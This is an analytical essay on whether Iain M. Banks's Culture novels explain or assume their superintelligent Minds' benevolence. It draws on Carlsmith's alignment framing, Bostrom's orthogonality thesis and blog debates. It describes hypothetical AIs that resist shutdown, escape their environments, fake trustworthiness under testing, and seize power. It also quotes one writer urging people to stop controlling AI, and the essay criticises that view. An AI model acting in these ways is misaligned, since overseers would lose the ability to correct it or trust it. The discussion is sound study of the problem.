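# Does Iain M. Banks's Culture explain how its AIs became benevolent, or assume it?

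## The Culture, its Minds and the alignment problem

The Culture is a fictional interstellar civilisation in which humans and artificial intelligences live together without money or written law. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set nine novels and a few shorter pieces in it, most of them published between 1987 and 2012. Its most powerful machines, called Minds, are superintelligent, meaning that they far outdo any human at almost every mental task. They run the ships and habitats where nearly everyone lives, and by the time the stories begin they have treated people well for thousands of years. Critics who work on or write about AI safety ask how that came about, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable machines behave this way. Some conclude that Banks assumed the answer. His defenders reply that he did give reasons, or that a novelist doesn't need to.

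The dispute matters outside literary criticism because people who build AI name the Culture as a future they want. Elon Musk told an audience in 2024 that the Culture books are probably the best envisioning of a future AI, according to a transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI*. Ferguson reports in *AI's Future Looks More Like Sci-Fi Than History* that Musk told The Economist in the summer of 2026 that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn on the novels too.

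### Banks and the series

Banks was born in Dunfermline in 1954 and studied English literature with philosophy and psychology at Stirling. The *Biography* on his official website lists the jobs he took afterwards (hospital porter, oil platform technician, law firm clerk), which he chose because they left time for writing. His first published novel, *The Wasp Factory*, appeared in 1984. He used the middle initial for his science fiction, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Banks, Iain M* lists eight more Culture novels. *The Player of Games* followed in 1988 and *Use of Weapons* in 1990, then *Excession* in 1996, *Inversions* in 1998 and *Look to Windward* in 2000. After a gap of eight years Banks returned to the series with *Matter*, and the last two novels were *Surface Detail* (2010) and *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). A collection, *The State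 of the Art*, came out in 1991. Banks died of cancer in June 2013, so he cannot fill in what the books leave out about the Culture's past.

The idea is much older than the first book. In Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012), Banks dated the first draft of *Use of Weapons* to 1974, when he was twenty. He wanted its hero, Zakalwe, a ruthless and damaged soldier, to be working for people who were demonstrably good, so he invented the Culture to employ him. Banks told the researcher Jude Roberts (2014) that he had thought of it then as a single-use solution to one plot problem. He was also reacting to the science fiction he was reading, as he found most of the British work too gloomy and most of the American work too right-wing.

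In 1974, "alignment" was still decades away from being a term for the problem of giving AI good aims, so Banks was not ignoring a research programme he should have known about. His account also clearly shows that he made the Culture good because the plot needed it to be, and then developed the rest of the society around that. This explains how he worked, but not whether he later found a convincing reason for the goodness.

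### What the Minds do

In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks puts the population at thirty trillion. Its people descend from seven or eight humanoid species, whose space-dwelling members formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago. Few live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and spin to produce gravity. One Orbital can eventually hold as many as fifty billion people. Its controlling AI, often a Mind, occupies the Hub at the centre of the ring and runs the transport, factories, maintenance and communications. Other citizens live on ships, the largest of which carry millions of people. Banks considers one of these ships as capable as a large state, arguably a whole planet.

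A Culture ship has no captain. Its Mind controls it as a brain controls a body. The ship doesn't need the humans on board to run, nor the drones, which are individual machines of roughly human intelligence with the standing of citizens. Banks describes both groups as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

In the Culture, anyone may propose a ballot on any subject, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. But a Hub or some other supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the result, while humans, often serving by rota, act more as liaison officers than as an executive. On a starship, even fewer matters can practically be put to a vote. Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova, which suggests that the ship decides and grants such requests as a favour.

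A conversation in *The Player of Games* shows how much the Culture depends on this arrangement. The hero, a games player named Gurgeh, is visiting a harsher society, where a local named Hamin asks him whether the Culture forbids anything. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, retells the exchange. Gurgeh explains that the Culture has no written laws and hardly any crime. People have few motives for it, and it is hard to get away with anything when everybody carries a terminal, the device through which citizens talk to the local Mind. Murderers don't get invited to many parties, and a drone follows them everywhere to make sure they never kill again.

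Banks treats this lightly, but it is quite a complete account of how the Culture restrains its humans. It involves no courts, statutes or police, and every safeguard Gurgeh mentions is a machine, apart from the missing party invitations. He describes nothing comparable for the Minds, and no human follows a Mind around. If a Hub decided to neglect or deceive the billions of people on its Orbital, their only protection would be its own character and that of other Minds. Privacy depends on the Minds' character too. As The New Atlantis notes, citizens can tell a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations, and the Minds appear to comply, at least for a time, though residents have no way to check.

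The Minds are benevolent but not infallible, and the novels portray their dealings with outsiders quite harshly. In the history behind *Look to Windward*, the Culture secretly intervenes to loosen the caste system of a species called the Chelgrians and sets off a civil war that kills billions. The Minds meant well and miscalculated. *Excession* has a darker case, in which a group of Minds manipulates the Affront, a species given to systematic cruelty, into seizing a store of mothballed Culture warships, so that the theft will supply an excuse for a war to stop the cruelty. So the critics want an explanation specifically for the Minds' steady good will towards the people in their care, whom they could mistreat at any moment.

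### The alignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue aims that its makers, or people at large, would endorse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of a series on solving the problem, defines it more exactly through two goals. One is to get the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cured diseases, faster science and an end to poverty. The other is to avoid what he calls a loss of control. In his terms, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, escaping the environment it runs in, or manipulating its own training. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this behaviour has become so widespread and uncorrected that rogue AIs are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

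For Carlsmith, the problem is that pursuing the benefits of superintelligent agents can lead to the loss of control. He considers it solved if people build such agents, learn to draw out their main useful abilities safely, gain the main benefits and avoid the disaster. Never building them would avoid the problem, and he thinks this should remain an option.

This is hard partly because developers don't write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line, but shape them indirectly, if "goals" is even the right word. They start from a very large set of adjustable numbers, score the outputs these produce, and let an algorithm change the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose doctors rate a medical assistant's answers. As long as the doctors can tell good advice from bad, a system that aims to give correct advice and one that aims to give advice they find convincing will both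 score well. The difference shows only when the questions get too hard for the doctors to judge, which is when people would most want to rely on the system.

Testing the finished system helps, but less than one would hope, because a machine that has an aim its makers would object to, and knows they are examining it, has a reason to behave exactly as a trustworthy machine would. Carlsmith's list of rogue behaviours includes deliberately misrepresenting one's own motives or capabilities. His underlying worry is that power is useful for almost any purpose, so systems with many different aims might have an incentive to seek it, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The hidden aim could therefore be mundane and involve no hatred of humans.

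Engineers usually learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, they build the next one better. But if the machine that fails is far more capable than its makers, they may not get a second attempt, because it could prevent them from switching it off or replacing it. This could also happen without a single plot by a single machine. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately and end up with all the power between them, even if they kept fighting and trading with each other.

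The Culture has not suffered a loss of control by this definition, even though its humans control very little. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AIs as a loss, and he leaves room for AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control, a description that fits the Minds well. He also arranges his disaster scenarios on a scale, according to how much power the AIs seized and how much people had already given them. At the far end, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies by general consent before anything goes wrong, and nobody can stop them when they go rogue. The Culture is permanently at that end of the scale, so whether it is a utopia or a catastrophe depends entirely on what the Minds want.

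Carlsmith's standard is also modest in some respects. He does not ask that a solution last forever or work for AIs of every level of ability, and he would be content if the first superintelligent systems safely helped with later ones. In Banks's novels, the good behaviour has lasted for millennia and extends to machines about as capable as he could imagine. To explain the Minds, the novels would therefore have to account for more than Carlsmith sets out to achieve.

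### Three questions inside "how was it done?"

Critics and defenders of Banks can easily misunderstand each other because "how was it done?" combines several problems. It helps to split it into three questions, with working labels that are not standard terms. Every answer in the following sections has to address all three.

The origin question is how the first powerful AIs came to have good values. If a shipping company built the first machine cleverer than its designers in order to cut costs, why would the machine end up caring about the crew? The Culture's founders had broken away from states and commercial concerns much like our own, and by Banks's chronology they acquired AI at around the time they began living in space. Someone among them, or among the powers they were escaping, built the first powerful AI.

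The persistence question is why those values last as AIs change and design their successors. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each generation of machines passes on 99.9 per cent of its concern for human beings. No single step would alarm anyone, but after a thousand steps only 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or a little over a third, of the original concern would remain. Real values may not erode so steadily, and they might even grow stronger, but their stability still needs explaining. The novels allow for drift, and use the word "Eccentric" for a Mind that has moved away from the Culture's usual values or habits.

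The checking question is how anyone could tell a trustworthy AI from one that only seems trustworthy. In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service* is a giant ship that has nominally left the Culture and passes for a harmless Eccentric. When the crisis comes, it releases a fleet of 80,000 warships. The fleet turns out to be on the Culture's side, but a neighbour who judged the ship by its earlier conduct would have wrongly thought it harmless, even if the fleet had been meant for that neighbour.

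An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If the founders were simply lucky with their first machines, that would explain where the benevolence came from but not why it lasted for the next nine thousand years. If every sufficiently intelligent being eventually arrives at good values, that would explain both, but people faced with a new and powerful machine would still have to work out whether it had done so yet. In practice, a reliable check would be more useful than either explanation, because makers could discard their failures and keep testing each new generation without knowing why the good machines were good. Whether a machine is good is also the only one of the three questions that has to be answered from outside the machine, by people less intelligent than it is.

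## The charge that the Minds' good will is assumed

Critics who say that Banks assumed the Minds' good will make different complaints. The simplest is that he never explains how the first powerful machines became benevolent. Some critics also argue that the reasons readers find in the novels, such as the Minds' enormous intelligence, can't explain it. Others worry that people who want to live in something like the Culture will think AIs become benevolent without deliberate effort.

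### What Banks left open

In his 1994 essay, Banks openly says that AI is "taken for granted" in the Culture stories. He defends the possibility of machine consciousness against people who think it needs a soul or some property that only living matter has, but he gives much less space to what conscious machines would want. He concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. If they don't refuse, he thinks it quite possible that they would help the civilisation they came from, and he adds in passing that their software "may be amenable to optimization in this regard". Doing that optimisation, and then finding out whether it worked, is most of the alignment problem.

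Banks explains the Culture's politics much more fully than its AIs' good will. He argues that a ship or habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient, so the state or company that owns it has only a weak hold on it. The owner can threaten to destroy it, but would lose its value by doing so. Killing a hundred rebels tends to produce two or three hundred more. Rebellions will therefore keep recurring, and since the rebels have to win only once, some group eventually gets away. Its members depend on one another to stay alive, which pushes them towards sharing, whatever economic system they started with. Banks sets out these steps, so a reader can object to any of them. He gives no comparable history for the AIs, which are already cooperating with the humans in the struggle to survive in space when they first appear.

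Banks's rule about rebellions even works against him here. Humans trying to control machines more capable than themselves would have to win every time, because a rogue AI needs to succeed only once. The same reasoning that makes the Culture's political freedom look likely therefore makes the Culture look lucky to have invented AI safely, unless the machines never wanted to rebel. Critics ask why they wouldn't have wanted to.

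Banks still hadn't filled in the Culture's early history by 2010, when Roberts asked him how much of its past he had planned and how much conflict there was in it. "I've never worked it out," he answered. He had left it open in case he wanted to set a story there, though he suspected that only the fully formed Culture, from the time of its war with a species called the Idirans, really interested him. The question was about conflict, not AI, so his answer is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks out of context. But the history he hadn't planned includes the arrival of the first powerful machines.

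Banks wasn't very interested in the debates about AI. He compared them to the arguments of engineers who, before anyone had thought of staged rockets, decided that no rocket could carry its own weight into orbit. He thought AI was coming, barring catastrophe, so it was pointless to debate whether it was possible. Debates about its nature were premature, he thought, though probably still worth having as preparation. The rocket comparison works better against doubts about whether AI is possible than against doubts about what its character would be. Engineers who showed that rockets could reach orbit still had to work out how to steer them, because the same rockets could also come down on a city.

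In the same interview Banks doubted that human beings, as they are, could build a utopia. He thought them too prone to xenophobia and violence, and suspected that they would have to change their own genes first. Yet he hoped that humans might still invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are" and stumble "blindly, unthinkingly" into utopia. He doesn't explain why the machines wouldn't share their makers' faults. They might not, since a machine needn't inherit human instincts. But a machine without human xenophobia may also lack human sympathy, and the Culture's citizens depend on the Minds' sympathy for everything they have.

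Speaking about faster-than-light travel in GamesRadar's *INTERVIEW Iain M Banks, Part One*, Banks called the science "an enabling factor for the story" and told readers not to take it seriously. In the essay he contrasts it with AI, which he calls probably inevitable if humans survive. Readers have to guess whether the AIs' kindness is a story convenience, like faster-than-light travel, or a prediction, like AI itself.

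### Intelligence without good will

One possible explanation is that the Minds are good because they are so intelligent. The standard argument against this is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore want to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

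The argument depends on his using "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any end. If its goal is to count sand, better planning will help it count sand, but won't lead it to conclude that counting sand is a waste of time. The agent would even have a reason to avoid coming to care about something else, because it would then count less sand.

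A superintelligence would presumably understand what people value better than they do themselves, but it would not necessarily care about those things. People still use contraception, for example, even though they have understood since Darwin that natural selection shaped them to leave as many surviving descendants as possible.

The main objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a high enough intelligence includes moral insight as well as skill at getting what one wants. On this view, some things are truly good or bad, a sufficiently able mind would see which, and anyone who fully sees that an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. Superintelligences would then tend towards the same good values, an idea called moral convergence. Philosophers still disagree about whether such moral truths exist and whether everyone who recognised them would be motivated by them. Bostrom tries to make his thesis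 independent of that dispute. He argues that even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely capable without ever forming such beliefs. Someone might refuse to call an agent without moral insight intelligent, but that agent could still be better at planning than everyone else.

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often each would occur. Kind Minds are among the possibilities, so the thesis doesn't make Banks's idea absurd. It also doesn't rule out that the methods people actually use to build AI tend to produce kind machines. But it does mean that we can't infer that a machine is kind just because it is very intelligent. Bostrom suggests other grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want. A competent designer may have given it certain goals,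 or it may have inherited them from a human mind that someone copied to make it. Either could explain the Minds, but both require somebody in the Culture's past to have succeeded at a difficult task, and Banks leaves open how that happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, discussed the Culture in his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). A reader suggested in the comments that the Minds might not need to be kind if they gain something by keeping people around. The reader credited Adam Smith, though the principle, comparative advantage, is usually traced to David Ricardo. A country that is better at producing everything still gains by specialising and trading with a less productive neighbour, so superintelligent machines might gain by trading with humans.

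Another commenter replied with a numerical example. Suppose that from one unit of resources a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. If the Mind divides its effort equally and the human makes a widget, together they produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. If the human's resources went to a second Mind instead, the two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, almost exactly twice as much. Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one can't or won't take the resources the weaker one lives on. The Minds clearly could take them, so their restraint depends on what they want.

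### BorisTheBrave's reading

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (September 2025), BorisTheBrave tries to work out from the novels alone what keeps the Minds good, if intelligence doesn't. He is a blogger who enjoys reading books against their evident intention. Because most of the novels take the perspective of the Culture's own members, he accepts claims about it only when evidence in the stories confirms them. He also refuses to explain anything by the needs of the plot. Banks made the Culture good because his soldier hero needed decent employers, but this rule excludes that explanation, so BorisTheBrave has to find a cause inside the story for every oddity.

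He argues that intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are good, since the novels contain plenty of superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values. This works against the strict claim that every superintelligence becomes good, because a single counterexample disproves it. But intelligence might still make good values more likely, or might produce them only in machines that develop in decent conditions. He also passes rather quickly over the difference between rejecting the Culture's values and being bad. A machine that refuses to meddle in other civilisations has rejected a central Culture value, and it might be right to do so.

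The argument has better support in what Banks told Roberts about Subliming, in which a civilisation or a Mind leaves the material universe for a higher form of existence. He called it ultimately a selfish act, and said the Culture has put it off to stay and make the universe a better place. BorisTheBrave describes Subliming as the normal next step for civilisations at the Culture's level of technology. If so, the most advanced beings in the galaxy normally do something Banks considers selfish, and the Culture's intelligence can't explain why it is an exception.

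BorisTheBrave next considers the Minds that go wrong, including the Eccentrics. He recalls from *Excession* that a Mind occasionally drifts so far that it goes rogue, and the Culture destroys it. He concludes that the Minds haven't solved alignment and "cannot/will not" inspect one another well enough to catch such drift early. His memory of *Excession* deserves some caution, because when a reader couldn't trace a ship he had mentioned, he admitted that an AI system had invented it while he was reminding himself of the plot. He deleted the line but said he wasn't going to check his recollections against the book.

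Even if he remembers the rogue Minds correctly, "haven't solved alignment" is too strong. Carlsmith's standard is avoiding a general loss of control, which allows for rare, contained failures, and the Minds have met it very well. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, where a commenter offered a compromise. The commenter suggested that the Minds can align systems somewhat less capable than themselves, much as people can more or less align simple ones, but can't align their equals. That would fit dependable drones and occasionally undependable Minds, but it would be bad news for humans, who have to align machines more capable than themselves.

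It also matters whether the Minds can't inspect one another or won't. If they can't, even superintelligences have no way to check a Mind's good will, and people have little hope of finding one. If they can but refuse on principle, a way exists and they choose not to use it. One LessWrong commenter favours the second explanation, saying that the Culture treats a mind as inviolable and would force its way into one only in war. The ship *Grey Area* in *Excession* breaks this taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission. Its peers disapprove and give it an obscene nickname but, as another commenter points out, none of them stops it. This is some evidence that the Minds restrain themselves by custom, at least where human thoughts are concerned, and some evidence against BorisTheBrave's view that they restrain each other by force.

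He asks why the Minds are comfortable making new Minds if some of them go bad, and reasons that they must have worked out that the arrangement is stable. It seems likely to him that a misaligned Mind can predict that it would lose a war against the established majority, and so complies or leaves. He concludes that the incumbents keep their position through physical strength and monitoring. This is guesswork, as he concedes with the words "presumably" and "it seems likely". The same facts fit a Culture in which nearly every Mind is sincerely kind and the warships are a last resort.

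His guess is hard to refute, though, which helps the critics. A kind Mind and a hostile Mind waiting for better odds would behave identically while the odds were bad. Thousands of years of good conduct would then be better evidence of the balance of power among the Minds than of their characters. But deterrence explains only why a hostile minority behaves well, not why the majority does. If most Minds were indifferent to humans, the same strength and monitoring would preserve that indifference.

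### Value lock-in

BorisTheBrave therefore traces the majority's values to the Culture's founding. He writes that the Culture "must have value lock-in", fixed on the values of the Minds present at the start. Under value lock-in, the values of those who held power at one time become permanent. This is more plausible among machines than among people, because human rulers die and their heirs disagree with them, whereas a machine could last indefinitely, copy itself exactly and design successors that agree with it.

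The "must" doesn't follow from anything he has shown. Enforcement keeps individuals close to the majority, but the majority can change. Parents and teachers have always corrected children's English, yet the language has changed so much in a thousand years that few people can read *Beowulf* in the original without training. The Minds could police dissent just as strictly and still have drifted a long way from their founders.

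He offers as evidence some of the Minds' habits that look arbitrary to him. They could simulate conscious beings but choose not to, yet they go to the trouble of maintaining physical humans. They intervene in other civilisations with half efforts or an absurdly light touch. They refuse to Sublime, which leaves their civilisation in stasis. All of these habits can be explained without a lock-in. Ending the simulation of a conscious being arguably kills that being. Banks told Roberts that lessons from failures like the Chelgrian civil war make later interventions less "risk-keen", and he gave a moral reason for not Subliming. But Minds with locked-in values would also sincerely give moral reasons for what they do.

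Readers on LessWrong were fairly relaxed about the idea. One commenter thought some lock-in is unavoidable, because a society that let people found a cult bent on exterminating everyone else might not last long, and even "live and let live" is a value that has to be maintained. Another used John C. Wright's *Golden Age* novels to show how a seemingly good rule can go wrong when it is made permanent. Wright's superintelligences, the Sophotechs, operate under a fixed law against using force themselves. They get round it by employing a soldier called Atkins, who long ago gave up his human rights for the purposes of war. Over hundreds of thousands of years, they fill whole civilisations with copies of him as decoys for an enemy that tortures and exterminates them.

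If BorisTheBrave is right about the Culture, the Minds stay kind because nobody can alter their kindness, and cruelty would have lasted equally well. Their benevolence would then depend on the first generation of Minds having had good values, and he doesn't know any better than anyone else why they did.

### Whether the citizens' happiness counts as evidence

BorisTheBrave thinks the Minds have shaped the people of the Culture, so he doubts it proves much to reply that those people are free and happy, whatever the machines' motives. The citizens seem oddly alike to him for such a vast population. Gurgeh, the competitive misfit at the centre of *The Player of Games*, would hardly stand out on Earth, and when the Culture needs a sociopath it has to recruit an outsider. He exaggerates the Culture's size, saying it outnumbers present-day Earth by five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000,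 when Banks's figure of thirty trillion makes the factor less than 4,000. Even so, one would expect to find more dangerous people among thirty trillion.

His best example is the birth rate. Most citizens have about enough children to replace themselves. But with artificial wombs and unlimited resources, anyone could raise an army of clones and bring them up to do the same. Starting from one such person, a group that doubled every twenty-five years would pass thirty trillion after forty-five doublings, or about 1,100 years. The Culture is nine thousand years old, so something is stopping people from doing this. He considers genetic engineering and propaganda as explanations for the citizens' sameness, but neither is needed here, since the Minds could decline to help. Even that would be a firm limit on what citizens may do, and Gurgeh doesn't mention it in his cheerful account of a society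 without laws.

There is some evidence for propaganda too. A LessWrong commenter recalls that Gurgeh's values begin to shift while he lives abroad and stops speaking Marain, the Culture's artificial language, and that his drone is there partly to watch for such changes. Banks told Roberts that Marain was supposed to be free from cultural bias while encouraging people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and happily admitted that this made it not neutral at all. The critic in The New Atlantis calls Marain a subtle but immensely powerful training in correct ideology.

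Human parents also shape what their children want, and can still love them. But if the Minds influence what people find satisfying, then people's satisfaction mainly shows that the Minds are good at producing it. Similarly, if an AI medical assistant has learned to give answers that doctors find convincing, their high ratings mainly show that it is good at convincing them.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the dispute over Subliming

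In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects that the Minds have taken over the part of main character. He doesn't charge that their good will is assumed, though his other writing might lead one to expect it. He considers the Culture the science-fictional utopia to beat. "The problem with the Culture is the Minds," he writes, comparing them to Aslan, the great lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He tells an imagined fan that he isn't complaining about the Minds' meddling.

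As a test, he asks whether people would prefer to live without Minds if they could have the same health, wealth, freedom and lifespan. He expects that many would. He writes that the humans need to be needed, but the Minds don't need them. He would like people to grow gradually into something like Minds themselves. He would also like the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience, if possible, because creating a new kind of sentient being is an enormous and irreversible step.

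All of this applies even if the Minds are kind. If a Mind's makers could prove that it was trustworthy, he would still consider it an extra lion, so no explanation of the Minds' benevolence would satisfy him.

In the comments beneath his post, readers arguing about Subliming come closer to making the charge. One observed that transformation into something far beyond human is common in Banks's universe, and that the Culture is unusual because it could do this but chooses not to. Anyone who disagrees Sublimes and no longer influences those who stay. Another commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* called Subliming "a big literary dodge of the very problem of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then do the same.

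If machines could improve themselves without limit, the first civilisation to build them should leave all the others behind. Banks needs a galaxy of rival powers at comparable levels, so he uses Subliming to remove any civilisation that gets too far ahead. A sympathetic respondent added that Banks had only a human brain to imagine superintelligences with, and that Subliming also explains the absence of near-omnipotent elder civilisations that should otherwise still be present.

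The commenter was complaining about power, but the device also affects the question of values. Self-improvement is the hardest test of whether a mind's values persist. In the novels, the minds that improve themselves the most leave the universe, so readers never find out how they would have treated the humans around them.

Another commenter recalls that, in the background to *Look to Windward*, an AI made without any taint of its creators Sublimes almost at once. The Minds that remain would then be a selected group, since those with no attachment to the people around them would already have left without harming anyone. This would help keep a population of machines friendly, and would partly answer the persistence question. But it works only because an indifferent machine in Banks's universe can leave and prefers to. On Earth it would have to stay, and would need the same land, energy and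 materials as everyone else.

Yudkowsky joined in to complain that Subliming was a later addition that made nonsense of the earlier books. He asked why neither the Culture nor the Idirans had increased their intelligence to win their war, if it was so easy to do. A reader replied that a Sublimed species already appears in *Consider Phlebas*. Yudkowsky, who had reread the novel before writing, answered that the word never occurs in it and that those beings are simply much older than the Culture. Someone else pointed out that Subliming wouldn't have won the war anyway, because the Sublimed stop caring about this universe. Yudkowsky was concerned with consistency in these exchanges, and again didn't discuss the Minds' motives.

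### What readers take from the silence

The remaining complaint is that the missing explanation misleads people who want a future like the Culture. Segal draws the conclusion that critics fear in *Iain M. Banks*, a book that credits the AI model Opus 4.6 alongside him. He writes that the Minds are aligned because they are good, and that they are good because "intelligence, freed from scarcity and fear, tends toward kindness". He calls this Banks's bet and says he makes it himself every time he sits down with Claude. He wants people to stop trying to control the intelligence they have built and start trying to deserve its partnership.

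Saying the Minds are aligned because they are good explains nothing, since "aligned" and "good" mean much the same here. Segal offers the novels as support for moral convergence, the claim about intelligence and kindness. The word "bet" is also misleading, because Banks risked nothing by imagining kind machines, whereas giving up control of a real one is very risky.

One enthusiast's view doesn't show how common this reading is. BorisTheBrave has heard a couple of people call for more stories like the Culture novels, and he thinks the long lives, teleportation and drug glands keep readers from noticing what the humans have lost. Other readers come away more worried. A commenter on his post sees the Culture's humans as beloved pets and expects that any superintelligence would eventually make all the real decisions. The commenter advises anyone whose best case is life as a house pet to think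 carefully before building a superintelligence. Banks told GamesRadar that a galactic civilisation resembling the Culture was vanishingly unlikely.

The complaint is more convincing about what the books leave out than about their effect on readers, which nobody in these exchanges has measured. Banks told Roberts that all the Culture novels take place in a stable, mature period, many thousands of years after the Culture began. None of their characters has to decide whether to switch on the first Mind, with no earlier ones to vouch for it.

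## The reply that Banks did give an explanation

The novels don't cover the first Mind, but Banks wrote about how the Culture makes new ones and why they turn out well. His reasons are scattered through his 1994 essay, his interviews and *Look to Windward*, and he never combined them into a theory. A defender can draw five arguments from them, about how the Culture designs its AIs, what any intelligent being would come to value, how a society raises its machines, which machines choose to stay, and how they restrain one another. Some of these arguments support each other, but two conflict.

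### The designers' list

Banks writes that for virtually all of the Culture's history, existing AIs have designed new ones "within very broad parameters". They design the new AIs to want to live, experience things and understand them, and to find their own existence and thinking rewarding, even enjoyable. He says the Culture's humans need to feel useful, but in its AIs the desire to experience largely replaces that need, and the galaxy gives them an inexhaustible supply of things to be curious about.

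This partly answers the persistence question. If intelligence doesn't determine what a machine wants, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then somebody has to decide it. Banks gives that job to the Minds, which are far more capable than any human engineer, and each generation of them can build the same few desires into the next.

But concern for others isn't on the list. A Hub could satisfy every desire Banks mentions while starving a town on its Orbital to find out how the people would behave. The desire to live may even make matters worse, because it gives a machine a motive to resist shutdown, which Carlsmith counts among the behaviours of a rogue AI.

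The Culture at least avoids giving its machines a grievance. Banks says that the Culture automates every job with machines well below the level of consciousness, so its AIs regard a computer running a factory as a glorified calculator. Conscious machines only supervise, and he expects them to find this work light and interesting. He thinks the kind of machine that would happily cooperate with people would hate to feel exploited, as people do, and would also hate to feel useless. This removes the usual motive for a slave revolt, but it doesn't give the machines a motive for looking after thirty trillion people. A Mind with no complaint against its passengers might still prefer to have the space they take up.

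Perhaps the Minds find people useful. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* points out that at any time the Culture has a handful of humans who can always make the right decision, and that it greatly respects them. One of these is Fal 'Ngeestra in *Consider Phlebas*. *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, describes her as a "Referrer", someone the Culture consults about intractable problems. A machine that wants to understand things would have a reason to keep her around, but that reason wouldn't apply to everyone else.

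A LessWrong reader suggests a different account of how the Minds were designed. The Minds use surprisingly little force when they intervene in other societies, so perhaps their makers once forbade them to influence humans directly, as a safety measure, and they stayed cautious after the rule was gone. This account at least includes deliberate safety work by the founders, which Banks never mentions. But it is hard to reconcile with how freely the Minds manipulate people in the novels, and a rule against interfering with people wouldn't make a machine care about them.

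The argument also doesn't explain how the first Culture AIs became benevolent. "Virtually all" of the Culture's history excludes the beginning, when there were no earlier Culture AIs to design new ones. Banks knew that somebody had to create the first AIs. Discussing whether real AIs would have anything to do with their human creators, he corrects himself to say that humans may have created only the AIs' non-human creators. He doesn't say what those people did right. In his interview with Roberts, he said that humans would have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", which he called another big ask. That could mean setting broad parameters and then stepping back, as a good parent might, but it would work out well only if the parameters were good to begin with.

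### Sentient values and the boring machine

Banks told Roberts that the Culture celebrates what we call human values, though he would argue they are "more like sentient values". He meant values to do with intelligence, empathy and altruism, with promoting everything from comfort to ecstasy, and with relieving suffering. If these values belong to sentient beings in general, a Mind could hold them without anyone having programmed them into it.

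In the essay Banks considers a machine that plainly doesn't hold them. A Von Neumann machine builds copies of itself, which build more copies, and unless something stopped it, it could eventually turn the whole universe into copies. Banks asks where the fun is in that. He argues that interest comes from moving from the unknown to the known, so any self-respecting AI would detest a universe in which uniformity had replaced diversity. It would think the project mad, ludicrous and, "perhaps most damning of all", boring. He suspects that only humans find such machines frightening, because we half-understand the obsession.

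Moral convergence would be a very powerful explanation if it were true. It would answer the origin and persistence questions together, since the first Mind would have found its own way to good values and any later Mind that strayed would tend to find its way back. It needs several things to be true at once:

- There are moral truths that hold whatever a particular mind happens to want.
- The kind of intelligence that lets a machine predict and plan also lets it find those truths.
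- A machine that finds them will want to act on them, strongly enough to override its other desires.

Bostrom replied that a very capable machine might never form moral beliefs, or might have stronger desires that override them. The moral truths would also have to favour the Culture's citizens. A superintelligence that sincerely worked out what was best might conclude that the galaxy's resources should go to beings who could enjoy them more.

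Banks himself probably didn't accept the first premise. In the essay he says that the question of life's meaning is meaningless, because answering it would require a moral framework beyond the only one we can comprehend without superstition. "We make our own meanings, whether we like it or not," he concludes, adding that the same "self-generative belief-system" applies to the AIs. If every mind makes its own meanings, something else has to explain why the Minds all make such similar ones. A defender could appeal to his remark that our moral framework is symbiotic with language. Perhaps any being that can talk and reason with others ends up with roughly the same morality, even though the universe contains no moral facts for it to discover.

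The novels are full of talkative beings who haven't become benevolent. BorisTheBrave's counterexample was the superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values, and *Look to Windward* has an especially grim case. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) describes the Chelgrian-Puen, a segment of Chelgrian society that has Sublimed, leaving the material universe, and runs a heaven for the Chelgrian dead. They refuse to admit those who died in the civil war until the living avenge them by killing an equal number of the Culture's people. They also enforce the caste system from heaven.

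One LessWrong reader offers a more cautious version of convergence, in which the Culture reflects the values of fully developed humans. The reader argues that "scarcity creates trauma creates perversion", and that most people turn out to be decent once they have everything they need. That would explain why good values are rare elsewhere in the galaxy. But the Chelgrian-Puen presumably don't go short of anything either. The theory is also about creatures who were damaged by want and recover when it ends, and a newly built machine has no earlier, kinder self to recover.

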